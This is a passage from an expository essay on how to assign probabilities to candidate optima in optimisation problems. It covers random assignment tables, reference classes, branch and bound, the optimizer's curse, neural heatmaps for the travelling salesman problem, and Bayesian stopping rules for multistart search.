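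Salez and Shah cite an earlier proof, by Shah and two colleagues, that the method finds the optimum of any table with a single optimum. It needs at most 2n times the largest cost, divided by the gap between the best and second-best totals, rounds. For the workers' table this limit is 2 × 3 × 9/3 = 18 rounds. For large random tables, Salez and Shah show that a fixed number of rounds, which doesn't grow with the table, gets all but a small share of the rows right. Each round takes about n² steps, so the total work also grows as n², compared with n³ for the Hungarian algorithm. The few errors may leave two rows with the same column, but one can repair this without adding much to the total cost.

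The recursion also shows how a credence changes as someone looks further into the table. If she knows only that an entry has a scaled cost of 1, her credence that it is in the optimum is 0.34. If she then explores the row's side of the tree far enough to be nearly certain that X₁ is 2, her credence rises to about 0.73, because the entry is in the optimum if X₂ exceeds −1, which has probability 0.73 under the logistic distribution. If X₁ had turned out to be −1, her credence would have dropped to about 0.12.

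Knowing both values settles the question, but it was not clear at first that she could always learn them by exploring the costs. Aldous had built the X's using extra random numbers and suspected that the costs alone might not determine them. Bandyopadhyay (2018), in *Bivariate Uniqueness and Endogeny for the Logistic Recursive Distributional Equation*, proved that the costs do determine them. In a very large random table, looking far enough in both directions should therefore drive her credence in an entry towards 0 or 1, even if she sees only a small part of the table.

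### How far apart the good solutions are

Aldous also proved that an assignment whose total is close to the minimum must share most of its entries with the optimal assignment. For any fraction δ there is some ε > 0 such that, in large random tables, assignments that differ from the optimum in at least a fraction δ of the rows have totals that are on average at least ε per row higher, in scaled units. *On the stability of solutions to random optimization problems under small perturbations* (2024) describes the optimal assignment as "effectively unique" for this reason.

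If a quick method finds an assignment with a total close to the expected minimum, she therefore has reason to think that most of its entries are right, though the chance that all of them are right may still be tiny. She cannot use the theorem to work out how close the total must be for 90% of the entries to be right, because Aldous argued by contradiction and did not calculate ε. He left open whether the same property holds for the shortest tour through random points in a square.

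In other problems, solutions of nearly equal quality can be completely different. In *The Overlap Gap Property*, Gamarnik (2021) considers splitting N numbers into two groups with sums as nearly equal as possible. If the numbers are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the smallest difference is typically about √N × 2^(−N). With 100 numbers, that is around 10⁻²⁹.

Suppose someone looks for splits with a difference below √N × 2^(−0.9N), which is larger than the minimum but still extremely small. A given split achieves this with a probability of roughly 2^(−0.9N), and two different splits both achieve it with a probability of roughly the square of that. The expected number of successful pairs that place a fraction q of the numbers differently is then about

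$$2^{N}\cdot 2^{N H(q)}\cdot 2^{-1.8N} = 2^{N(H(q)-0.8)}$$

where H(q) is the entropy, in bits, of a yes-or-no event with probability q. The exponent is negative when q is below about 0.24. For 100 numbers there are roughly a thousand successful splits, and almost certainly any two of them differ on about a quarter of the numbers or more, however one labels the groups. Finding one of them therefore says little about where the best one is.

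Gamarnik calls this the *overlap gap property*: any two near-optimal solutions are either very close together or far apart. The property also limits what algorithms can do. If we gradually change the numbers until they form an unrelated set, and run the same algorithm at every stage, its output has to cross the gap at some point, because near-optimal solutions of the final problem are far from those of the first. A *stable* algorithm, whose output changes only slightly when its input does, can't make such a jump, so at some stage its output isn't near-optimal. *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) calls the property a provable barrier, unlike earlier arguments based on how solutions cluster, which only suggested why such problems might be hard. The barrier doesn't apply to unstable algorithms.

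### One entry, several credences

Suppose an entry has a scaled cost of 2 and is the cheapest in its row. Its chance of being in the optimal assignment is 0.21 given only its cost, and 1/2 given only its rank. Given both, the chance in this ensemble is still 1/2. Gaps in a Poisson process have no memory, so if the row's other entries all cost more than 2, their excesses over 2 are distributed like the costs in a new random row. X₁ is then 2 plus a logistic variable L₁, and the criterion 2 < X₁ + X₂ becomes 0 < L₁ + X₂, which has a probability of 1/2. The same argument works for any cost, so the cost makes no difference once the entry is known to be the cheapest in its row.

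If the entry is the smallest in its column too, X₂ is also 2 plus a logistic variable L₂. The criterion becomes L₁ + L₂ > −2, and the probability rises to 1 − h(2), or 0.79.

| What she takes into account | Chance that the entry is in the optimum |
|---|---|
| Scaled cost of 2 | 0.21 |
| Cheapest in its row | 0.50 |
| Scaled cost of 2 and cheapest in its row | 0.50 |
| Scaled cost of 2 and cheapest in its row and column | 0.79 |
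| The whole table | 0 or 1 |

All of these frequencies are correct for the same ensemble, but they differ because each treats the entry as a member of a different group. Philosophers call the question of which group to use the *reference-class problem*. In 1949, Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which one can compile suitable statistics. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* explains this rule with the example of estimating a patient's chance of hepatitis from the records of similar patients.

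This rule can still apply to a table that she has read in full. The narrowest class contains only tables identical to hers, so its frequency is either 0 or 1, but she doesn't know which until she has solved the problem. Until then she has no statistics for that class, so under the rule she uses the narrowest class whose frequency she has worked out. On this reading, the rule suits someone with limited time to calculate, and her probabilities change as she works out frequencies for narrower classes.

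*Objective Probability* (2013) makes Reichenbach's idea precise by defining a sentence's probability through the smallest reference class with known statistics. The definition needs an axiom that connects each sentence to an individual and a property, but this axiom covers only non-mathematical sentences. "BAC is the optimum of this table" is mathematical, so applying the definition to optimisation goes beyond the paper's assumptions.

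A second difficulty is that the available classes may overlap without either containing the other, as with costs of 2 and cheapest entries. The probability for both together was easy to calculate in that example, but *Computing Reference Classes* (2013) points out that often nobody has statistics for the combination. A Bayesian can instead start from a prior and update it on samples, but she still has to decide which samples are relevant, which the paper regards as another way of choosing a reference class.

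The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that practically every interpretation of probability faces some version of the reference class problem. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) separates his metaphysical version, about which class is the right one, from an epistemological version, about whether a person could find out. The metaphysical version is easy to answer for a fully specified table, because the right class is the class of identical tables. The epistemological version is the one that matters to someone who hasn't solved the optimisation problem.

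*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference-class problem "is not actually a problem". The paper treats a probability as a model's prediction and connects it to frequencies through calibration, which requires that events given a 21% chance happen about 21% of the time. On this view, someone who uses only costs and someone who uses ranks can both be right. That seems to fit the table above, but their credences aren't equally useful. Someone who has also checked the column would profit from betting against either of them, and someone who already knows the optimum could mislead all three by choosing which features to point out.

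### Tables that are not random

All these figures assume that the costs are independent and have a positive density near zero. Aldous notes that in large tables only this density affects the limit, so uniform costs give the same fractions as exponential ones. The limits change when very low costs are rarer. For random points in a plane, the chance that two points lie within a distance x of each other grows as x² for small x, so the recursion needs a different Poisson process.

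Dependence between the entries can cause much larger errors. Suppose the 30 jobs differ so much in size that every worker's costs rank them in the same order. Each job goes to exactly one worker, so only one worker gets his cheapest job and one gets his 30th cheapest. The chance that a given worker gets his cheapest job is then 1/30 instead of about 1/2.

She can notice this before solving the problem, because the smallest entries all lie in one column, whereas in a random table they would be spread over about 19. She can also correct for it by subtracting each job's average cost from its column, which doesn't change the optimal assignment, as in the Hungarian algorithm. This removes the effect of job size, but the adjusted costs may still not behave like independent exponential costs.

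The objection that success on random-looking questions tells us little about other questions is harder to answer. It is a theorem that the last digits of large primes are 1, 3, 7 and 9 equally often in the long run, so a person who guesses accordingly will do well. But the number of essentially different ways to do calculus on n-dimensional space (smooth structures) is exactly one for every n except 4, and infinite for n = 4. Someone who had checked a hundred other dimensions would be very confident of the wrong answer for n = 4.

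Optimisation has a similar contrast. Gamarnik discusses the problem of finding, in a club of N members, the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else. If each pair is acquainted independently with probability 1/2, the largest group almost certainly has about 2 log₂ N members when N is large, and a very simple method finds a group about half that size. For arbitrary clubs, no fast method can guarantee a group within even a factor of N^0.99 of the largest, assuming the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP.

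For a few problems, success on random instances implies success on all instances. For example, a fast method for calculating a quantity called the permanent on random tables of numbers would yield a fast method for all tables. Gamarnik would like a similar result for finding the largest group of acquaintances, but thinks existing techniques cannot prove one.

An ensemble can come from past instances instead of a formula. A factory that has solved last year's assignment problems can count how often each worker got his cheapest job and use those frequencies for today's table. Theorists face the same choice of ensemble when they judge a fast estimator by its average error, since an estimator that does well on random tables may do badly on the factory's. Assignment problems are easy enough to solve that the factory can count as many as it likes. For travelling salesman problems with many thousands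 of cities, the only instances available to count are those somebody has solved, and these may well have been the easier ones.

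## What a partial computation says about the optimum

Someone can take her prior from the frequencies in an ensemble and then start computing, but she will often have to stop before she finishes. An unfinished computation may prove that certain candidates are not the optimum, or it may only make some candidates more likely than others. A proof holds whatever her prior was, but a shift in the odds depends on likelihoods that somebody has to supply.

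### Ruling candidates out

In the workers' table, the lowest costs in the three rows are 1, 2 and 4. Every assignment takes one entry from each row, so no assignment costs less than their sum, 7. Suppose the woman has also added up BAC and got 8. The costs are whole numbers, so only a total of 7 could beat it. That would require every worker to do his cheapest job, which is impossible because job A is the cheapest for both worker 1 and worker 2. She has therefore proved that BAC is the optimum with two sums, instead of the six needed to check every assignment.

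The 7 comes from a *relaxation*, which is the original problem with a rule removed. She dropped the rule that two workers can't share a job. Every assignment allowed in the original problem is also allowed in the relaxed one, so the lowest cost in the relaxed problem can't exceed the lowest in the original. In the travelling salesman problem, removing one leg from a tour leaves a path that connects all the cities. The shortest network of roads connecting all the cities is easy to find and can't be longer than that path, so its length is a lower bound on the length of every tour.

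Some heuristics provide bounds too. If a direct leg is never longer than a detour, a method that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 always finds a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. If it returns a tour of 300 km, the shortest tour must be at least 200 km. *TSP with Predictions* (Eliáš, Grandoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work has improved the factor only to 1.5 − 10⁻³⁶.

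*Branch and bound* splits the candidates into groups and calculates a bound for each. Suppose the woman has only the assignment from the rule of thumb, ABC at 11. She splits the six assignments by worker 1's job, and for the other two workers takes the cheapest entries outside that column:

| Worker 1's job | Bound on the group |
|---|---|
| A | 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 |
| B | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 |
| C | 9 + 2 + 5 = 16 |

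No assignment in the groups for jobs A and C can cost less than 11, so she can discard both groups. In the group for job B, the smallest entries happen to lie in different columns, so 8 is the cost of an actual assignment, BAC, and she is done. In a larger problem, she would split the remaining groups again.

This is Bayes' rule with a likelihood of zero. If CAB were the optimum, she could not have found a bound of 16 for its group and a candidate that costs 11. Her credence in CAB therefore drops to 0, whatever it was before. The bound doesn't determine how she should redistribute that probability. If she has calculated only the bound for job C, rescaling gives each of the other four assignments 1/4. That is right only if the bound was equally likely whichever of the four was the optimum. Bounds can also shift the odds between groups that they don't eliminate. For example, the bounds of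 8 and 11 would have given her a reason to favour the group for job B before she checked whether any assignment cost only 8.

A solver can rule out nearly all the candidates and still leave a lot of uncertainty about which one is optimal. With 30 workers, equal credences over the assignments have 108 bits of entropy, and ruling out 99% of the assignments removes fewer than 7 of those bits. If a solver has eliminated all but one in a trillion, about 2.7 × 10²⁰ assignments remain.

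### Shifting the odds

For evidence that doesn't eliminate anything, it is convenient to write Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

Here ¬H means that H is false. The first fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which is 0 when the evidence rules H out.

The second-smallest entry in a row of a large random table has a prior probability of 1/4 of being in the optimum, or odds of 1 to 3. Suppose a good heuristic solution includes this entry with probability 0.9 if the optimum does, and with probability 0.1 if it doesn't. (Both likelihoods are invented.) If the entry appears in the heuristic solution, the odds become 9 to 3, which is a probability of 3/4. If it doesn't appear, they become 1 to 27, or a probability of about 0.04.

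If she repeats this for every entry in the row with the same likelihoods, the credences add up to only 0.88, although the worker must get exactly one job. The cheapest entry, which the heuristic left out, drops from 1/2 to 0.1, and the entries after the second fall to a combined 0.03 or so. It is better to treat the worker's possible jobs as competing hypotheses and ask how likely the heuristic's choice was under each. If it had a 0.1 chance of choosing the second-cheapest entry whenever another entry was right, the credences are 3/4 for the second-cheapest, 1/6 for the cheapest and 1/12 for the rest. These add up to 1, but each column must also add up to 1, and updating the rows separately doesn't ensure that.

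### If another candidate had been the best

The figures of 0.9 and 0.1 are hard to justify. A heuristic without random choices always returns the same solution for a given table. No possible world contains the workers' table with CAB as its optimum, so it is unclear what the heuristic would have returned if CAB had been optimal.

One could change the table to make CAB the optimum and run the heuristic again, but the result depends on which costs are changed. Lowering worker 1's cost on job C from 9 to 0 makes CAB the cheapest assignment, with a total of 7. The heuristic picks the 0, the 2 and the 5, which gives CAB. Adding 10 to the costs of workers 2 and 3 on job C also makes CAB the cheapest, at 16, but the heuristic now picks the 1, then the 5, and ends with ACB at 24.

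A likelihood therefore needs an ensemble, which supplies many tables in which the optimum varies. With two workers and two jobs, the rule of thumb takes the smallest entry and the one diagonally opposite. It fails if these two entries add up to more than the other two, which has probability 1/4 for independent exponential entries and 1/6 for independent uniform ones. Someone who starts with even odds and learns only which assignment the rule picked should therefore give that assignment a probability of 3/4 of being optimal in the exponential ensemble and 5/6 in the uniform one. The likelihoods differ here even though the two ensembles give the same frequencies for the optimum in large tables.

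### Heuristics that agree for the same reason

Suppose a second heuristic also includes the entry from the invented example, and has the same likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1. If the two heuristics are independent given whether the entry is in the optimum, she can multiply her odds by 9 again, which raises them to 27 to 1, a probability of 0.96. If the second heuristic always copies the first, she learns nothing from it and should stay at 0.75. If it copies the first half the time and is otherwise independent, their combined likelihood ratio is about 15.5, and her credence should be 0.84.

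Real heuristics tend to share ideas, such as starting from the smallest entries, so they can make the same mistake. We can't measure how dependent their errors are from a single table, because that dependence is also a frequency in some ensemble of tables.

Runs of a single solver can also be dependent, which affects whether to restart a run that has not yet found an answer. *Dynamic Restart Policies* (Kautz, Horvitz and colleagues, 2002) considers a randomised solver whose runs take either 10 or 100 steps. If each run is equally likely to be short or long, independently of the others, the best policy is to restart after 10 steps without an answer. But if every run takes 10 steps on some instances and 100 on others, a run that is still going after 10 steps shows that the instance is a slow one, and restarting every 10 steps will never solve it.

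### Learning from solved instances

She could estimate the likelihoods by running the heuristic on past instances with known optima. But the solved instances may be the easier ones, which is a problem for any frequencies counted from them.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose half of a factory's instances are easy and half hard. On easy instances, the heuristic includes an entry with probability 0.95 if it is in the optimum and 0.05 if it isn't. On hard ones, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2. The factory has solved all the easy instances and a tenth of the hard ones.

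| Where the likelihoods come from | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a prior of 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved instances | 14.4 | 0.83 |
| All instances | 6.2 | 0.67 |
| Hard instances | 3 | 0.50 |

Only hard instances remain unsolved here, so the last row is the relevant one for an instance the factory has tried and failed to solve. But that row has the fewest solved examples.

### The optimiser's curse

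Adding up the costs in an assignment gives its exact total, but many searches have to compare estimates instead. A dispatcher may judge each way of dividing a city among her vans by a short run of the solver, or judge a schedule by simulating a few days of it. *The Optimizer’s Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the best estimate will, on average, turn out worse than estimated. This happens even if each estimate is correct on average, because an option is more likely to have the best estimate when its error is favourable.

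In their example there are three options, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the best estimate is too favourable by 0.85 on average. A year later, Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced their figures for options of unequal value, which a faulty simulation had made too small:

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
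|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

With a gap of 1, the original paper had given a disappointment of only 0.22.

For costs, *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality. If Vᵢ is an estimate of the cost cᵢ and is correct on average, then

$$E\big[\min_i V_i\big]\le \min_i E[V_i]=\min_i c_i$$

On average, then, the lowest estimate is no higher than the optimum's true cost. The candidate she picks may not be the optimum, so its true cost can be higher still.

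Smith and Winkler's remedy is to put a prior on the true costs and choose by the posterior means. Suppose the costs in an ensemble are normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the errors have standard deviation σ. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat c_i=m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V_i-m)$$

Let m be 100, and let τ and σ both be 10. With three candidates, the lowest estimate averages 88, but the candidate behind it has an average true cost of 94. The correction moves each estimate halfway to 100, which raises the average lowest estimate from 88 to 94 and removes the bias. This works quite generally because the full set of estimates determines her choice. The posterior mean of the chosen candidate is its average true cost given those estimates, so selecting it adds no further bias.

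The correction requires the right prior. If she assumes a τ of 20, the corrected figure averages 90.4, which is still too low, and if she assumes 5, it averages 97.6, which is too high. Even with the right prior, the bias disappears only on average over the ensemble, and the estimate for any one instance can still be too high or too low. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so after selection. The paper deals with online experiments in which a company uses the same data to pick the best version of a product and to estimate how good it is. Its method adjusts the correction separately for each experiment to make it depend less on the prior.

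A blog post with almost the same title, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. This is true when all the errors are equally large, because the correction then leaves the ranking unchanged. When the errors are unequal, the correction can change the choice. Suppose lower is better, and one candidate has an estimate of 84 with an error of 10, while another has 86 with an error of 5. The corrected estimates are 92 and 88.8, so the second is the better choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's objective, and treats bias in the value of the selected option and regret about the choice as separate targets.

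### Predicting how long a solver will run

In *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems* (2013, first presented in 2001), Horvitz, Ruan and colleagues made an early attempt to learn likelihoods from data, using a solver's behaviour as the signal. They studied puzzles in which the solver must fill 380 blank cells in a 34-by-34 grid so that each of 34 symbols appears once in every row and column. They made each puzzle by erasing cells from a complete grid, so they knew that it had a solution without solving it. This avoids a bias towards puzzles that someone managed to solve, but it also excludes impossible puzzles.

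The solver made some of its choices at random, so its running time varied widely even on a single puzzle. For one puzzle, Horvitz and colleagues collected 4,000 runs for training and 1,000 for testing. They recorded features of the search over its first 1,000 choices, such as how evenly the remaining blanks were spread and how deep the search had gone. They left out runs that ended within those 1,000 choices. A Bayesian model used these features to predict whether a run would take longer than the median.

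| Test | Accuracy | Accuracy from base rates | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One puzzle, specialised solver | 96.3% | 48.9% | −0.134 |
| Ten more puzzles, each with its own model (average) | 81.2% | 49.7% | −0.388 |
| A new puzzle for every run, specialised solver | 71.5% | 53.9% | −0.562 |
| One puzzle, general-purpose solver | 60.3% | 51.7% | −0.651 |

The log score is the average natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores −0.693, and one who is right 71.5% of the time and always states 71.5% confidence scores −0.598. The model scored −0.562 on new puzzles, which suggests that its probabilities were reasonably well calibrated as well as informative.

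The 96.3% figure is of little use to someone with an unsolved problem, because its model was trained on thousands of completed runs on the same puzzle. The 71.5% figure is closer to her situation. One useful feature for the general-purpose solver was the number of possible solutions it had already ruled out, so that number was also evidence about how much work remained.

Kautz and colleagues used such predictions to abandon runs that looked slow. This reduced expected running time by 20% to 50% on four sets of problems, compared with the best fixed time limit.

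Running time can also be evidence about the answer itself. Horvitz and colleagues mention a 1995 system by Horvitz and Klein that updated the probability of a mathematical claim as a theorem prover kept running without a result. The same reasoning applies to tours. Suppose someone gives a credence of 1/2 to the existence of a tour shorter than 500 km, and thinks that her solver would find one within an hour with probability 0.8 if it existed. After an hour without success, her credence should be 0.1/0.6, or 1/6. The 0.8 is again a likelihood that needs an ensemble. (Inference from many independent runs has methods of its own.)

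### Networks that predict the optimum

More recent work trains neural networks to predict parts of the optimum directly. For problems that include yes-or-no choices, *Apollo-MILP* (2025) uses a network to estimate the probability that each choice is yes in the optimal solution. A search then refines the predicted solution. The method uses the result to decide which choices to fix, then repeats the process on the smaller problem that remains.

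The training data consist of optimal or near-optimal solutions to each instance. Near-optimal solutions are easier to collect, which should reduce the bias towards easy instances. But the network then learns how common a choice is among good solutions. This may differ a lot from the probability that the optimum includes that choice in problems where near-optimal solutions can lie far apart.

For the travelling salesman problem, the networks usually output a *heatmap*, which gives each pair of cities a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the best tour is to go directly between them. *HeatACO* (Lin, Mei and Zhang, 2026) compared four networks' scores with known tours. On instances with 1,000 cities, about 4% of the legs that one network, DIFUSCO, scored between 0.01 and 0.05 were on the known tour, so those scores were about right as probabilities. But its scores between 0.4 and 0.5 were far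 too low, because about 87% of those legs were on the tour.

Lin and colleagues therefore treat the scores as a ranking, not as calibrated probabilities. A tour uses only two legs at each city, so their method favours a leg only if its score exceeds the third-highest at a city. For DIFUSCO on 1,000 cities, 86% of the favoured legs were on the known tour, compared with about 22% of all legs with a non-negligible score. This implies a likelihood ratio of roughly 20, much higher than the 9 in the invented example.

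These frequencies hold for cities scattered at random, and some of the networks did much worse elsewhere. On a standard 2,392-city instance from a real application, one network gave a non-negligible score to 493 legs per city, compared with about four on random instances, and still missed 16% of the legs on the known tour. For another network, the share of favoured legs on the known tour fell from at least 61% to 38%. Someone who had measured the likelihoods on random cities would have been badly overconfident here. She could have noticed the 493 legs per city without knowing the optimum, but she would have needed the optimum to calculate the 38%.

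It is also unclear how much the networks add to a simple rule. Eliáš and colleagues cite an argument by Xia and others that a score based only on distance works as well as a network's when an intensive search follows. When Lin and colleagues combined such a score with their search and a standard repair step, it gave slightly longer tours than the networks at 500 and 1,000 cities. But at 10,000 cities its tours were 0.54% longer than the known optimum, compared with 1.29% to 1.75% for the networks.

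Eliáš and colleagues prove how good a tour one can build from a heatmap of a given accuracy. Let w(e) be the length of leg e and p(e) its score, and let χ(e) be 1 if the optimal tour uses the leg and 0 if it doesn't. The error of the heatmap is

$$\eta=\sum_e |p(e)-\chi(e)|\,w(e)$$

Their algorithm picks each leg at random with probability p(e), then finds the shortest network connecting all the cities, counting the picked legs as having zero length. It pairs up the cities that have an odd number of legs in this network so that the total true distance between pairs is as small as possible, and turns the result into a tour by skipping repeat visits. If no detour is shorter than the direct leg, the expected length of the tour is at most the optimum plus 2η.

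Nobody knows η before knowing the optimum, but someone with calibrated credences can calculate its expected value. A leg with credence p adds 2p(1 − p) times its length to the expected error. Suppose, for simplicity, that every leg she considers possible has the same credence. If that credence is 0.9, the average tour is guaranteed to be at most 40% longer than the optimum. If it is 0.875, the bound is 50%, which Christofides's method guarantees without predictions. A low η doesn't show that someone is calibrated, because a person whose honest credence in a leg is 0.4 can reduce her expected error by reporting 0.

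*Learning-Based Hierarchical Approach for Fast Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) uses both proofs and learned frequencies to estimate the optimal cost. Its network takes the instance, a proved lower bound and an upper bound as input, and its prediction always lies between the two bounds. The confidence level comes from *conformal prediction*, which measures the network's errors on solved instances kept out of training and sets a margin wide enough to cover, say, 90% of them. The bounds hold for any instance, but the 90% is an average over new instances from the same distribution as the solved ones and could be much lower for the hardest.

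## Estimating the optimum from repeated heuristic runs

The likelihoods for a heuristic's result usually have to come from other instances, which may be quite unlike the one being solved. If the heuristic starts from a random point, running it many times on the same instance provides more evidence by showing how often the results repeat. If 20 runs all end at the same tour, there are probably few others to find, but if they end at 20 different tours, there are probably many more.

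### Counting the local optima nobody has found

A *local search* starts from a candidate solution and makes small improvements, such as replacing two legs of a tour with two shorter ones, until it reaches a local optimum. If the search makes no random choices after the start, each starting point leads to one local optimum. The starting points that lead to a given local optimum form its *region of attraction*.

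Boender and Rinnooy Kan (1985), in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, turn this into a complete statistical model. Suppose there are k local optima, and the region of optimum i contains a share θᵢ of the starting points. If every starting point is equally likely, each run ends at optimum i with probability θᵢ, so n runs are like n rolls of an uneven die with k faces. The probability that the optima turn up n₁, n₂, …, n_k times is

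$$P(n_1,\dots,n_k)=\frac{n!}{n_1!\cdots n_k!}\,\theta_1^{n_1}\cdots\theta_k^{n_k}$$

Someone who has done the runs knows neither the number of optima, k, nor each optimum's share of the space. She also can't see how many optima the runs missed, so she has to add up the probabilities of all the lists of counts that would look the same to her. Boender and Rinnooy Kan report that maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the data most probable, gives an infinite estimate for the number of optima. They therefore use a prior that makes every whole number k equally probable and, for a given k, every division of the space into k shares equally probable.

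With this flat prior on the shares, all lists of k counts that add up to n have the same probability, so the rest is a matter of counting lists. There are C(n+k−1, n) of them, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If exactly w optima turn up, there are C(k, w) ways to choose which ones, and C(n−1, w−1) ways to divide the n runs among them with at least one each. The likelihood of k is therefore

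$$P(w\mid k,n)=\frac{\binom{k}{w}\binom{n-1}{w-1}}{\binom{n+k-1}{n}}$$

Suppose 20 runs have found five different tours. The likelihoods for all k from 5 upwards add up to 1.81, and dividing by this gives the posterior:

| Number of local optima | Chance that 20 runs find exactly five | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 8 or more | | 0.36 |

Six is the most probable number, but the long tail pulls the mean higher:

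$$E[k]=\frac{w(n-1)}{n-w-2}=\frac{5\times 19}{13}\approx 7.3$$

So she should expect to have missed two or three.

The formula breaks down when nearly every run ends at a new tour. With 17 different tours from 20 runs, the posterior mean is 323. With 18 it is infinite, and with 19 there is no posterior, because the prior spreads its probability over infinitely many values of k and the runs provide too little information to concentrate it. On a travelling salesman instance with thousands of cities, a local search may hardly ever end at the same tour twice, in which case this model is of little use.

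### Has the best one turned up?

The probability that all the local optima have turned up is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{w}\frac{n-1-i}{n-1+i}$$

which is 0.20 for 20 runs and five optima. The regions already found are expected to cover most of the space, though:

$$\frac{(n-w-1)(n+w)}{n(n-1)}=\frac{14\times 25}{380}\approx 0.92$$

The next run therefore has a chance of only about 0.08 of ending somewhere new.

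Her credence that the shortest of the five tours is the optimum also depends on whether good local optima have large regions, so neither figure is that credence. If each local optimum is equally likely to be the best one, whatever the size of its region, her credence is the posterior average of w/k, which simplifies to 1 − w/(n−1), or 0.74. If the chance of being the best is proportional to the size of the region, her credence is 0.92. It could be far below 0.74 if the best tour is hard to reach.

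These formulas depend only on n and w. The posterior for k is the same whether one tour turned up 16 times and four others once each, or all five turned up four times each. In 1953 I. J. Good published a different estimate, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, which takes the chance that the next run finds a new tour to be the fraction of runs whose tour turned up only once. This estimate is 0.2 in the first case and 0 in the second, while Boender and Rinnooy Kan's model gives 0.08 in both.

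### When to stop

A simple rule is to stop when the expected number of optima rounds to the number found. If n runs have found w distinct optima, the expected number still missing is w(w+1)/(n−w−2). The rule therefore requires 67 runs when five optima have been found and 321,202 runs when 400 have been found.

Boender and Rinnooy Kan prefer rules that weigh the effort of more runs against the loss from stopping too early. They try four loss functions, all measured in runs. The table shows what each loss function implies for five optima, using the weights from their tests. The last column assumes that no new optimum is found and that the searcher looks only one run ahead.

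| Loss from stopping too early | Expected loss after 20 runs | Stops after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 if any optimum is missing | 798 | 152 runs |
| 100 for each missing optimum | 231 | 56 runs |
| 1,000 times the fraction of optima missing | 263 | 69 runs |
| 1,000 times the share of the space not covered | 79 | 37 runs |

A rule that looks further ahead can do better. For three of the losses, Boender and Rinnooy Kan prove that after a certain number of runs another is never worthwhile, and they work backwards from that point to find the best decision at every earlier stage. The loss that penalises each missing optimum has no such limit, so there they look one run ahead.

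They tested the rules on seven standard functions with between two and ten local minima. The number of runs had to roughly double for each new minimum. As in the table, the penalty for missing any optimum led to the longest searches and the penalty for uncovered space to the shortest. On the function with ten minima, only the penalty for missing any optimum kept the search going long enough to find a minimum that the other rules missed, but the search then ran about twice as long as necessary. On the easiest functions, the estimates were slow to settle on the right number of minima, perhaps because a prior that treats two minima and two million alike is a poor fit for such functions.

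Lagaris and Tsoulos, in *Stopping Rules for Box-Constrained Stochastic Global Optimization*, ran an independent test on 21 functions, with 100 searches each. The rounding rule found every minimum on most of them, but it needed many function evaluations when there were many minima. On a function with 400 minima, it used about 8 million evaluations, while the most efficient of their own rules found all 400 with 212,000. On some artificial functions the rounding rule stopped much too early, finding on average 13 of 30 minima in one case and 12 of 100 in another.

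They also tried stopping the search once the model's probability that all the minima had been found exceeded 0.7. On the function with 30 minima, these searches found 18 on average. If at least 70% of them had found all 30, the average would have been at least 21, so the model's probability was too high for this function. The 0.7 is correct only on average over functions drawn from the prior, and this function was evidently not typical of them.

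### How much the prior matters

Boender and Rinnooy Kan defend the flat prior for users who know little or nothing about the function, and note that its effect fades as the runs accumulate. After 20 runs it still matters a lot:

| Prior | Expected number of optima | Probability that all have turned up |
|---|---|---|
| Every k equally likely, flat prior on the shares | 7.3 | 0.20 |
| Probability of k proportional to 1/k, same prior on the shares | 6.8 | 0.27 |
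| Every k equally likely, more unequal shares expected | 9.9 | 0.06 |

The last row replaces the flat distribution over shares with a Dirichlet distribution with parameter ½, a standard choice that puts more weight on very small regions.

If an optimum's region is small enough, more runs won't find it. Suppose five local optima share almost the whole space, and the global optimum's region takes up one millionth of it. The rounding rule would stop after 67 runs. The chance of having found the global optimum by then is about 1 in 15,000, but the model would give a probability of 0.63 that no optimum was missing. The model is this confident because its flat prior makes tiny regions extremely improbable. With six optima, the prior probability that any of them has a share below one in a million is only about 0.00003.

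### Extrapolating from the lowest costs

Boender and Rinnooy Kan's posterior depends on how often results repeat, not on their objective values. Another approach uses only those values. For example, if the best results cluster just above 500 km, the optimum is probably not far below them.

The theory comes from a result that Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett published in 1928. Let a be the lowest possible cost, and suppose that just above it the chance of a random result below z is about C(z − a)^c, for some constants C and c. The chance that all of m independent results exceed z is then

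$$\big(1-C(z-a)^c\big)^m\approx e^{-mC(z-a)^c}$$

So the lowest of the m results approximately follows a *Weibull distribution*:

$$F(z)=1-\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{z-a}{b}\right)^{c}\right],\qquad z\ge a$$

Here b sets the spread and c the shape, and the lower end point a is the optimal objective value. One fits the curve to the lowest result from each of several groups. Rardin and Uzsoy (2001), in *Experimental Evaluation of Heuristic Optimization Algorithms*, explain that a common shortcut is to treat each local optimum as a group minimum, since it is the best of the many candidates around it.

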